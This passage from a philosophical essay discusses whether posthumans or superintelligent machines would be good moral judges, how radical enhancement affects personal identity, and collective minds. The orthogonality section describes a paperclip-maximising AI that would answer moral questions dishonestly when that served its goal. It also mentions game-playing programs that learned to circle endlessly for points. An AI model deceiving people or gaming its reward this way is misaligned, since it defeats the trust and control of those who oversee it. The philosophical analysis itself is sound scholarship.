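Lewis asks who "we" are in his own definition. If posthumans had different dispositions from ours, something could be a value for them and not for us. Some philosophers would therefore not call such a theory realist. Kirwin (2023), in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, counts a view as anti-realist if it makes a person's reasons depend on her desires, although she notes that others classify the same view as realist.

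### What we would want if we knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, had a related idea about what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than we are. He did not trust any programmer, including himself, to write down the correct moral principles. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) therefore proposes that the machine work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. The machine would act only where our wishes, extended in this way, largely agreed.

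In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people but really because he hates him. Yet Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of what Fred really wants.

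This gives the right answer because Fred wants to be kinder. Himmler admired men who had overcome their pity, so becoming more the person he wished to be would have made him even worse. Yudkowsky's method combines everybody's ideals rather than relying on one person's, and assumes that people influence one another as they grow. It also gives more weight to strong and settled wishes, so one held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. But there is no guarantee that strong and settled wishes will be kind.

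Yudkowsky also worried about going too far beyond what people now want. He measured the "distance" of an imagined wish by how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is today. She might agree at once, agree only after a long education, or never understand it. In everyday life, he thought, we should act on a friend's behalf only when the friend would readily agree. He could imagine handing the world over to wishes that nobody today can understand, but he would want "a comprehensible reason" for doing so.

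He suggests giving such distant wishes more weight as reasons to prevent something than as reasons to do something. His example is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. He was unsure whether to build this rule in from the start, and wrote that he might scrap the whole proposal within a year.

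Yudkowsky did not have a posthuman in mind as a moral guide. Even a posthuman who was once an ordinary human would be only one of the many people that human could have become, and would have developed apart from the rest of humanity.

### Can one mind compare every life?

All these theories need a judge that knows what very different lives are like. In 1994 the American philosopher David Sobel argued that no single mind could know this in the way the theories require. If the judge lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, the later lives would not be the same for it as they are for the people who live them. For example, part of what it is like to grow up in an isolated religious community is not knowing any other way of living, and a judge who remembered being a sailor and a film star could not experience that.

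Alternatively, the judge might forget each life before starting the next, and recall them all at the end. It would then have to compare the memories of a monk who thought pleasure trivial with those of a hedonist who thought prayer a waste of time. The monk and the hedonist would rank the two lives differently, and the judge could not learn from their memories whose ranking to use. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that someone needs particular traits and concerns to experience a life as its owner does. A judge that could take up every point of view in turn might have no settled character of its own, and it is unclear why such a being's preferences should have any authority over me.

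A posthuman's larger memory would let it hold more lives in mind, but it could not be ignorant and well informed at the same time. Even if it sent out a thousand copies of itself to live one life each, it would still have to decide which of the returning copies to believe. Sobel's argument is strongest against the idea of a judge who can settle every question about value. It is much weaker against the claim that wider experience can improve judgement on some questions. Someone who has been both rich and poor knows something about money that most of us don't, even if she hasn't lived every other kind of life.

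### Idealised judges who disagree

Even if we ignore this problem and imagine a version of you who knows everything, there may be many such versions, and they may want different things. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, observes that ordinary people's values often depend on whom they meet and what they read first. Two idealised versions of you might likewise have the same information but disagree because they learned it in a different order.

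Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This enhanced self shows him its favourite world, which consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It cannot explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, and it admits that the patterns are probably not conscious. Yet it insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith sees no obvious way to tell whether his enhanced self has discovered something precious or has come to value the wrong thing.

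A method of idealisation must include full information, but that alone would not exclude the versions that have lost their way. A novel might contain no false statements or bad arguments and still turn most of its readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call it an education after reading it, but whether her ideal self should read it depends on whether we regard it as an education or a kind of brainwashing.

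A person could use her present standards to choose the method that produces her ideal self, but then any mistake in those standards would affect the result. She could let her ideal self choose the method, but she doesn't know which ideal self to ask until she has one. The ideal self's approval of the method that produced it isn't enough either, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might look back on the brainwashing as the moment he realized what matters.

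Carlsmith allows that the problem may be smaller in practice. Hardly any plausible version of him would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so he can be fairly sure this would be a mistake. Where the versions disagree, he suggests treating them as advisers and deciding for himself how much to trust each one. This seems sensible, but it means we would still have to judge for ourselves, even if we could consult an idealised judge. The same applies to an actual posthuman, which would be at best one more adviser.

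### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

A posthuman might not care about morality at all, although the discussion so far has assumed that it is trying to get morality right. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, published in 2012, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He says "almost" because, for example, a very simple mind could not have a goal too complicated for it to represent. His best-known illustration is an enormously intelligent machine that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips, and turns everything, including us, into paperclips.

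Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The idea that this skill places no limits on our ends goes back to Hume, who thought that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not what to want. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Bostrom points out that his own thesis does not require Hume to be right. Even if moral beliefs could motivate us by themselves, a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh them.

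If there are no moral facts, the paperclip maker is not mistaken, at least by its own standards. In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Carlsmith asks whether morality's apparent authority can be explained if what we should do depends on what we care about. The orthogonality thesis is also consistent with moral realism. As Dung explains, a being could give better answers to moral questions than any human philosopher and have no interest in acting on them. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would also have no interest in giving us those answers honestly unless doing so led to more paperclips.

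The thesis concerns what is possible, which may not be likely. An enhanced human being would start with human motives, and the enhancement might not change them. Dung's evidence comes from AI. Programmers can train a system to be extremely good at scoring points under almost any rules they choose, including rules that make no sense to us. Some game-playing programs have learned to circle endlessly because this earned more points than playing the game properly. He accepts that we do not yet know whether the same holds for systems that can handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks.

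### Would understanding a reason be enough?

Many people find it hard to believe that a brilliant mind could devote itself to something as pointless as paperclips. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, but this is weak evidence. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who both won the Nobel Prize in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis, and eight of the fifteen men at the Wannsee Conference, which organised the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates.

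Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have a better argument. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so a being with greater general intelligence should be able to ask this too, and if its goal were to make paperclips, it would see that they are not worth making. Dung replies that a being may be able to reconsider its goals but have no motive to change them. If it cares only about having more paperclips, it has no reason to give up that goal, because doing so would lead to fewer of them.

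But people do change their deepest aims after thinking about them, so he has to explain why the machine would not. He suggests that its goal might be like our drives for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. The comparison does not help him much, because hunger strikers sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause. He is more convincing when he says that humans and machines may differ in this way, though that makes his conclusion less relevant to an enhanced human.

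Another argument is that some goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Monday. Parfit thought this man was failing to respond to a reason, since agony is just as bad on a Tuesday. It may seem equally arbitrary to care about agony only when it is one's own. If so, a being that fully understood what pain is like would see a reason to prevent anyone's pain.

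A Humean can answer that a being can understand others' pain very well without minding it, as a skilled torturer does. And even if Parfit is right that some goals are irrational, a being could still be good at achieving them, which is all that Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, sets out an argument that relies on moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. The argument is that if there are moral facts, they can be known, and internalism is true, then a superintelligence would know those facts and be motivated to act on them. In the 2020 survey, 41 per cent of specialists accepted internalism or leaned towards it, and 45 per cent favoured the opposing view. Many internalists claim only that a rational or psychologically normal person will be motivated, and a posthuman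 might be neither.

Dung argues that even the strongest form of internalism would not protect us. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and be completely unmoved by them. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that he is not making real moral judgements, perhaps because he uses the word "ought" only to report what other people call wrong. They could say the same about a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills us all to make paperclips. Häggström's argument therefore works only if a superintelligence must make real moral judgements, which needs a separate argument.

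Theories like Lewis's build a connection with desire into the belief that an act is right (Smith 1989). But if what is right depends on what humans would desire under ideal conditions, a posthuman could know what is right and desire something else, just as I can know what a cat would enjoy for dinner without wanting to eat it.

Much of this dispute depends on what "intelligence" means. If it means skill at getting what one wants, a posthuman could be highly intelligent and still be no better than us at seeing what is worth wanting. If it also includes responding well to moral reasons, a more intelligent being would by definition be a better moral judge, but its inventions or skill at chess would not show that it was more intelligent in this sense.

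### When its judgement appals us

In *Living with artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold say we should want powerful machines to be "ethically as well as cognitively superhuman". They also ask whether such machines would end up policing our values. If a being knew better than we do, it might seem foolish not to do as it said.

Many philosophers are uneasy about taking moral beliefs on trust, even from a reliable source. In Alison Hills's example, Eleanor wonders whether eating meat is wrong and, instead of thinking it through, asks a trustworthy friend, who says it is. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she does not understand why, so she will not know what to say when somebody asks her about oysters. This is a reason to want explanations from a posthuman, but not to ignore its advice when the stakes are high, just as a patient may be wise to have an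 operation she does not understand.

The greater difficulty is knowing whom to trust. Sarah McGrath points out that we can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but we have no similar way to check a moral expert. We can check the posthuman's moral judgements only against our own moral opinions, which it disagrees with.

Probability theory can show how much our own opinions matter here. Say that we start out 80 per cent confident that the posthuman is a sound judge and think there is a 20 per cent chance that it has gone wrong. We also think that a sound judge would have only a 1 per cent chance of wanting to redistribute babies, while one that had gone wrong would have a 10 per cent chance. Once it announces its plan, the probability that it is sound becomes

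(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 0.29

It is therefore reasonable to trust it much less than before, though not to dismiss it. But the 1 per cent figure came from our own view of the plan. Someone who thought a sound judge as likely as a corrupted one to support the plan would remain 80 per cent confident.

History suggests that horror is an unreliable guide to what is wrong. In about 1785 Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish sex between men, because it harmed nobody. He never dared to publish it, and England went on hanging men for sodomy until 1835. In the early twentieth century, many eminent scientists supported sterilising people they considered feeble-minded, and G. K. Chesterton and many Catholics were horrified. Most of us now think that Bentham was right and the eugenicists were wrong. Bentham's opponents could not identify the harm they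 feared, while the eugenicists held false beliefs about heredity and gave little weight to the interests of the people they wanted to sterilise. We are judging both cases by present moral standards, but the eugenicists' mistakes about heredity were factual and do not depend on those standards.

It would help to separate the factual claims in the posthuman's argument from the moral ones. If the posthuman says children do far better with carefully chosen carers, we can look for evidence. If the claim is false, we don't need to worry about the rest of the argument. If it is true, we still have to decide how much the bond between parents and children matters, but we will know that this is where we disagree.

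We could also test whether its arguments persuade people because they are good. A posthuman might be able to persuade us of anything. Carlsmith mentions the suggestion that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked equally well for a different message. We could ask the posthuman to argue for its plan in front of one group and against it in front of another, trying equally hard both times. If it converted both groups, its success with the first would be weak evidence that the plan is good. The test would miss an argument like the egoist novel, which works because of its content.

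Agreement among several posthumans would be better evidence if they came from different cultures, had different enhancements and had not influenced one another. We should give their agreement less weight if they all stood to gain from it. For example, enhanced adults who expected to receive most of the babies would be less credible than those who concluded that they owed the rest of us half their income.

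Yudkowsky considers letting one tolerant and broad-minded person, a "Last Judge", preview the future a machine was about to create and approve or reject it, but he is not sure this would be wise. He thinks most American abolitionists of 1800 would have been disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and might have rejected the year 2000 for that reason. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us too. But a rejection would do less harm if we could reconsider it later, which is a reason to try the posthuman's plan on a small scale, with volunteers, before deciding.

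Many Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective farming communities, tried something similar. For decades, their children slept in communal houses under the care of trained staff, though they saw their parents every day. All of these kibbutzim had given up the practice by the end of the 1990s, and many of the parents who wanted their children at home had grown up in the communal houses themselves. They knew that life first-hand and had every opportunity to become attached to it, so their rejection counts for more than the horror of outsiders. The posthuman might answer that its carers would be better, or that these parents were giving in to an instinct it had already taken into account. We could then ask it what trial result would change its mind.

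## Would becoming such a being be good for us, and would it still be us?

A person could take a posthuman's advice on everything and still not want to become one. Bostrom sorts the objections to posthumanity into five levels. Three are practical: that nobody can create posthumans, that it would cost too much or be too risky, and that it would be bad for society. The other two are that posthuman lives would be worse than ours, and that such lives might be excellent but becoming posthuman would still be bad for us. Bostrom sets the practical objections aside and answers these two. He claims that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way, though he allows exceptions.

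### Would posthuman lives be worse?

Kass fears that mastery over our nature would make us shallow. He points out that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and thinks that trying to turn him into "more than a man" might do so too. He also warns of the world in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens live on drugs and easy pleasures. Bostrom replies that these people are not posthumans, because they live no longer than we do and their rulers have deliberately stunted the minds of most of them. This is a fair answer about the novel, but people who could choose their own moods might become just as easily contented without a ruler forcing them.

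A long life might also become dull. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an immortal life would end in unbearable boredom. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, reports Martha Nussbaum's suspicion that this view reflects Williams's own temperament, and Richard Momeyer's reply that appetites such as hunger and sexual desire renew themselves. Bostrom adds that cleverer beings could find harder problems, and that someone who has learned to enjoy Schoenberg may still enjoy folk songs. That is true of some people, but others who have learned to hear when a singer is flat can no longer ignore it.

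Bostrom also compares us to a tribe that has never left its narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees vast plains and lakes, and suggests that they probably hold great riches. Posthumans could live in far more ways than we can, so it would be surprising if all the best ways of living were among those open to us. But it would be equally surprising if all the worst ones were. The analogy is a good reason to think that excellent posthuman lives are possible, but not that we would find them before the bad ones.

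### What makes someone the same person?

Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than Joe Bloggs, Bostrom's example of an ordinary man. But if a surgeon gradually turned Bloggs into Haydn, wiping out Bloggs's memories, aims and personality, it is hard to see what Bloggs would gain, and he might no longer exist.

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person at different times. One answer is bodily continuity. You are the child in the old photograph because your body grew out of that child's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions animalists, who hold that we are fundamentally biological organisms. On their view, a person would survive any enhancement that kept the organism alive, but would not survive uploading, since software is not an organism.

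Another answer is psychological continuity. The English philosopher John Locke thought that a person extends as far back as her memory. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 with the story of a boy who is flogged, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's theory, the general is the same person as the officer and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy. Locke's successors avoid this absurdity by requiring only an unbroken chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits.

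In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguishes this chain, which he calls continuity, from connectedness, the direct links such as remembering an experience or still holding a belief. Connectedness comes in degrees, while being the same person is all or nothing. Parfit argues, partly from imaginary cases in which one person divides into two, that continuity and connectedness are what matter in survival, whether or not we call the later person the same. If he is right, someone considering a radical enhancement should worry less about whether the result would be her and more about how much of what she now remembers, wants and loves would remain.

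The bioethicist Walter Glannon argues that a life of 200 years would be undesirable because such links could not last that long. Agar also doubts that normal human memory could sustain a person's identity over such a life, though a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he has little evidence. Bostrom replies that people can plan projects lasting centuries, and that better memory might be one of the enhancements. He adds that Glannon's argument would also make it undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being two, and two-year-olds make no plans for their forties.

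### Ninety small enhancements

Bostrom thinks a person's identity is safest if enhancement adds new capacities without removing old ones or preventing her from using them. The change should also be gradual, freely chosen and consistent with the story she tells about her life. She should keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships. He doesn't insist on every condition, and some protect her identity much less than others.

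Marta, an imaginary primary school teacher, is 30, plays second violin in a bad amateur quartet and rings her sister every Sunday. She has one small enhancement a year. Each is safe, she chooses it freely, and she is always glad she did. Each also replaces 5 per cent of the memories, aims, tastes and traits she has at the time, perhaps no more than an eventful year would have changed anyway. If the losses fall evenly on old and new, the share of the original Marta left after *n* enhancements is 0.95ⁿ. This is 49 per cent after 14 enhancements, 10 per cent after 45, and 1 per cent after 90, when she is 120. By then she has left the quartet, because she could hear every wrong note, and stopped ringing her sister, because she found her sister's speech too slow.

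Marta's body has stayed alive throughout, and she has changed very little from one year to the next, so she counts as the same person on both the bodily theory and the theory that requires only a chain of year-to-year links. On Parfit's view, the chain matters somewhat, but nearly all the direct links between the earliest Marta and the latest are gone.

The result isn't necessarily acceptable just because every step was. Marta at 30 agreed to one small change, and nobody ever asked her about the whole series. By the time she agreed to the sixtieth enhancement, she had only about a twentieth of her mental life in common with the woman who agreed to the first. It doesn't follow that the series was bad for her. Without enhancement she would probably have died by 90, so for the last thirty years the alternative was being dead. The loss came earlier, because at 75 she had kept a tenth of her old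 self, while an ordinary woman of that age might still be playing in the quartet.

In *Weak transhumanism* (2023), the philosopher Cian Brennan proposes spreading the steps over many generations. Adults would have only moderate enhancements, and each new generation would catch up with the previous one before birth or in early childhood. People remember almost nothing from before the age of three and have few settled values by then, so no adult would be cut off from her past. Each generation could also decide to stop.

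This would spare everyone Marta's losses. But people alive today would probably never become posthuman, so it does little to show that becoming posthuman could be good for us. Cian Brennan concedes that most transhumanists may be dissatisfied for this reason. Earlier enhancements would also have changed the standards later generations used to decide whether to stop.

### Promises and ways of life

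Even if Bloggs survived the change, it might prevent him from keeping commitments that matter to him. Bostrom imagines that Mr Bloggs is committed to never going against his wife's deepest wishes, and that she does not want him to become posthuman. Becoming posthuman might then be bad for him on the whole, whatever he gained in health or understanding. Bostrom replies that few people have commitments of this kind, and that posthumans could complete most of their projects better than we can. He is right about projects, but keeping a commitment to a person may not be enough. A husband who always knew what his wife was about to say might keep every promise he had made her but no longer enjoy her company, which was why he had made the promises.

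A broader worry is that what is good for a living thing depends on its way of life. A clover would not benefit from turning into a rhododendron, and perhaps posthuman life is likewise good only for those who are already posthuman. Bostrom answers that plants have interests only in a loose sense, whereas people's interests depend partly on what they care about. Our present needs also don't give us a reason to stay as we are. A woman who needs sleep has a reason to go to bed tonight, but not a reason to refuse a change that would end that need.

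Few people value needing sleep, but if a treatment removed a mother's need to be with her children, she would no longer miss them, and most mothers would count that as a reason to refuse it. Bostrom accepts that individuals can have interests of this kind. He denies only that human nature gives all of us interests that rule out becoming posthuman.

### Agar's case for stopping at moderate enhancement

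Agar thinks radical enhancement would cut people off from much of what they value. He calls a change transformative if it alters someone's mind or body in a way that warrants a significant change in how she evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. His example is the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people in their sleep. The victims keep all their memories but can no longer love or feel ambition. They think life is much better this way and try to convert everyone else.

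Agar grants that radical enhancement would be useful, since cleverer scientists might cure more diseases. He is concerned about activities we value for their own sake. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could evaluate 200 million positions a second. Someone with a brain chip that did the same could match it, but Agar thinks she would lack the experience Kasparov had of developing his talent over the years.

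The rest of us would lose something too. We enjoy great feats partly because we can imagine accurately what it is like to perform them, which is roughly what Agar calls veridical engagement. A club chess player can follow Kasparov's struggle because it is a better version of her own, but she can't imagine searching 200 million positions. A radically enhanced person might have the same difficulty with her own past and find her old achievements boring.

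Moderate enhancement would not break these connections. A club player who improved enough to compete with grandmasters would still know what it is like to overlook a bishop. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), Agar concludes that modest enhancement is good for the person who has it, but radical enhancement may not be.

The argument is most convincing about games, which need players of limited ability. It is weaker about health, because people enjoy being well just as much when the cure was easy. Agar also predicts that people with centuries left to live would give up fast cars and exotic travel, but the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that young people already risk decades of life for fun. It adds that descendants who found our hardest problems boring could look for harder ones.

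They could, but they would still have lost interest in ours. Bostrom begins his paper with Bishop Berkeley's remark that if we knew what it was to be an angel for one hour, we would return to this world with loathing, even to sit on its brightest throne. Bostrom presumably quotes this as a recommendation. Agar could quote it as a warning, particularly to people with families.

### Is it like growing up?

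Growing up also changes what people value. A boy of six may love his toy tractor more than anything and at 30 be unable to see why, yet nobody thinks growing up harmed him. Bostrom argues that if a kind of identity we might care about survives growing up, it could also survive becoming posthuman, and if it doesn't, losing it is no disaster. He adds that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would think it a misfortune when somebody failed to.

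This refutes the idea that losing touch with one's old values is always bad. It doesn't show that a particular loss is harmless, because severe dementia can also change a person profoundly. Children differ from the adults Agar has in mind. A six-year-old has few old friendships or long-term plans to lose, and if he never matured he would depend on other people all his life. A contented woman of 50 has much more to lose, and she has no such need to change unless nearly everyone around her has already become posthuman.

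Blackford observes that adults also make choices that will change their values, such as having children or joining the army. He thinks these choices can be reasonable because adults' present values include some openness to change. But a medical student can watch doctors at work before joining the profession, while there are no radically enhanced people to watch. Blackford therefore compares radical enhancement to setting off on a risky adventure. Unlike Agar, he does not oppose it, but he would proceed in moderate steps, pausing to assess the results.

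### Asking those who know both lives

Once some people had become posthuman, we could ask them whether it was worth it. Mill proposed a similar test for pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). If all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. He thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and said that a fool who disagreed would know only his own side of the question. Socrates may never have been a fool, so he may not have known both sides either. A posthuman who used to be human would be better qualified to compare the two lives, having experienced both.

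Bostrom uses a similar argument for longer lives. In one survey, only 27 per cent of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but he thinks old people are better judges of old age. Another study asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much of their remaining life they would give up in return for excellent health. About 41 per cent would give up none, and the patients were generally willing to give up less than was expected by the people answering on their behalf. Similarly, many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living.

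Mill's test may be unreliable here because enhancement may change a judge's preferences as well as her experience. The victims in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* would pass the test, since they have lived both ways and all prefer the new one. But they would probably have said so however bad the new life was, so their agreement is no evidence that it is good. Mill also discounted the preferences of people who abandon higher pleasures for lower ones, saying they have usually lost the capacity for the higher. Agar could say the same of a posthuman who no longer enjoyed human life.

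This shows that we could not settle the question by counting satisfied posthumans, though they might still be right. Learning to read also changes what people enjoy, and we don't think it corrupts their judgement. Regret would be especially strong evidence, as it was on the kibbutzim, because it goes against the pressure to approve of what one has become. It would also be strong evidence if someone reversed her enhancement and then wanted it back, provided the enhancement had not left her with a craving. She would be judging by her old preferences, though she might remember her posthuman thoughts no better than we remember dreams.

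### Choosing what one cannot imagine

Someone deciding beforehand still has her own preferences, but she doesn't know what she would be choosing. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches us something we can learn only by having it and changes the standards by which we judge it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines that you have a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that it is marvellous and that you can't understand what it is like while you are human.

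People often make big decisions by imagining how each option would turn out. Decision theorists formalize this by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If you have no idea what being a vampire is like, you have no value to put into the sum. You could use the value your vampire self would give it, but Blackford quotes Paul's question about such choices: "Which set of preferences should you be most concerned with?" Agar answers that you should use your current ones. Paul suggests that you might instead choose according to whether you want to discover who you would become.

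Her argument proves that we can't decide whether to choose radical enhancement by imagining whether we would like the life. Someone who refuses because she pictures a cold and lonely genius has no better grounds than someone who accepts because Bostrom promises music that is to Mozart as Mozart is to bad Muzak. But the argument leaves open whether the life would be good, and we can have other reasons for choosing. We can refuse to become vampires because we object to drinking our neighbours' blood, or choose enhancement because we want to avoid dementia, without knowing what it is like to be a vampire or to be 170.

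Both difficulties are mildest for a longer healthspan. A healthy woman of 80 knows what a healthy year is like, and another one would probably not change her preferences much. At 81 she could reconsider whether she wants another. After two centuries of such years she might have changed as much as Marta, but through living, as people do now. Both difficulties are much more serious for the new emotions Bostrom hopes for, because we can't imagine having them, and anyone who had them might no longer be able to judge them as we would.

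## Would it be one individual or a collective mind?

Marta changed almost completely over ninety years, but there was only one of her at a time. If she had linked her brain to other people's, it might have been unclear whether she and they were one being or several. Such a union is usually called a hivemind. The best-known example is the Borg in *Star Trek*, who absorb whole species into a single collective.

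Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020), argue that becoming something like the Borg could be good for us. They use "hivemind" in two senses. In the broad sense, a hivemind is any agent of some moral significance that several individual agents form together. In the narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the whole, so that nobody could recover them as separate beings and only the whole matters morally. Danaher and Petersen think groups can move from one to the other by degrees.

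### Two kinds of unity

They measure the degrees on two scales. Rational unity is the extent to which a group shares beliefs, aims and decisions, so that it reasons and acts as one agent. Phenomenological unity is the extent to which its members share experiences, such as seeing or feeling the same thing. The table gives rough positions for four cases:

| | Rational unity | Phenomenological unity |
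|---|---|---|
| A long-married couple | High on some matters, such as money and children | Almost none |
| A firm | Fairly high about its business, low about everything else | None |
| Conjoined twins with linked brains | Limited, since each has her own wishes | Partial, if the reports are right |
| The Borg | Almost complete | Almost complete |

Danaher and Petersen think couples can act as one agent for long periods even though partners argue, since a single person also has conflicting wishes. They are more doubtful about nations, which contain too much disagreement.

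The scales measure different things. A firm can decide to close a factory without feeling anything, while the twins might both feel a pinch and disagree about what to do next. A large firm can design an airliner, which no human could do alone. If a firm counted as a single being, it would arguably be posthuman already, at least in cognition.

Two people watching a sunset share an experience in the weak sense that each has a similar experience of her own. In a stronger sense, they would share a single experience that belonged to both of them. Danaher and Petersen count posting photographs online as a small step towards phenomenological unity, but this only gives more people similar experiences. It is not obvious that making two experiences more alike would ever turn them into one.

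### How a group can reject what its members accept

A group needs some way of turning its members' opinions into its own, and the obvious one is a vote. List and Pettit (2002) explain in *Aggregating sets of judgments* why this can go wrong. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay for breaking a contract. By law, he is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and he broke it (Q).

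| | P: was there a valid contract? | Q: did he break it? | P and Q: is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q, and rejects "P and Q". If the court votes only on liability, the defendant pays nothing. If it votes on P and Q separately and draws the conclusion that follows, he has to pay. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can be consistent and sometimes overrule the majority.

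In another of their examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can afford to lose the pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so each claim has a majority of two to one. If the group acts on those majority judgments, it will make a sacrifice that every member opposes.

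List and Pettit also prove that changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers for every combination of consistent opinions the members might hold if it treats all members alike and settles every question in the same way, using only their opinions on that question. Voting on the questions at different times doesn't help either. A political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June may find in September that it has to cut other services, even if most of its members oppose the cuts.

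The dilemma suggests that a group's view is not simply the sum of its members' views. Suppose the court always votes on P and Q separately and accepts what follows. In the case above, only Judge 3 thinks the defendant is liable, and the court makes him pay. In another case, Judges 1 and 2 think there was no contract, while Judge 3 thinks there was one and that the defendant broke it. Again only Judge 3 thinks the defendant is liable, but this time the court clears him. So we cannot work out the court's decision on liability just from what each judge thinks about liability.

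The verdict still follows from the judges' opinions on P and Q and the court's rule, so sceptics conclude that a group agent is only people following a rule. They can add that people manipulate rules. If Judge 2 wanted the defendant to go free, she could pretend to think that he had kept to the contract, and Q would then fail by two votes to one. To explain this verdict, we would need to know what Judge 2 was trying to do, and talking about what "the court" believed would only mislead us.

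A court that has to give reasons for its verdicts, and stick to them in later cases, has commitments that may differ from those of every judge on it. This is a real form of rational unity, even though nobody has the experience of being the court, and the sceptics are right that it is not an additional person.

Rovane (2014) draws a more radical conclusion. She argues that rational unity always results from effort and will, and that it can arise in a group, in a whole human life, or in part of a human being. On this view, we can't assume that a single human being is a single agent either. For example, a man who hides his cigarettes from himself in the evening and hunts for them in the morning would have to make an effort to become a single agent.

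### Sending signals between brains

People in firms and courts communicate by talking, but technology might let people communicate more directly. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes the first such link between people. One person imagined moving a hand, and a computer detected this from electrical activity at the scalp. A magnetic pulse to another person's brain then produced a movement that the pair needed in a computer game.

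Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019), in *BrainNet*, linked three people at a time, who played a simplified version of Tetris in separate rooms. The Receiver had to decide whether to rotate a falling block so that it would fill a gap that only the two Senders could see. Each Sender looked at a light flashing 17 times a second to send "yes", or at one flashing 15 times a second to send "no". A computer used the Sender's brain activity to identify which light the Sender was looking at, then sent a magnetic pulse to the back of the Receiver's head. The pulse was strong enough to make her see a flash for "yes" and too weak to do so for "no". After she chose, the Senders saw the result and could advise her once more.

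Five groups each played 16 rounds and got 81 per cent right on average, where guessing would have given 50 per cent. The researchers also made one Sender unreliable by falsifying that person's message in 10 of the 16 rounds, and the Receivers gradually learned to rely on the other Sender.

Each message carried at most one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the two Senders' pulses had to be eight seconds apart for safety. The Receiver's decisions reflected only about a third of a bit of information from the reliable Sender, less than a spoken instruction would have conveyed. The Receiver also had to interpret each flash. She did not see the gap through a Sender's eyes or share anybody's thoughts about it. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) accordingly suggest in *Merging Minds* that we may be in an era of "technologically connected minds rather than collective minds".

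Animal experiments have joined brains in a different way. Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, used brain recordings from two or three monkeys to move one virtual arm. In one version, one monkey controlled the arm's horizontal movement and another its vertical movement. With long training, the monkeys' brain activity became more closely correlated. But the system sent no signals from one brain to another, so the monkeys shared the arm roughly as two people share the work of carrying a table.

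### Twins who share part of a brain

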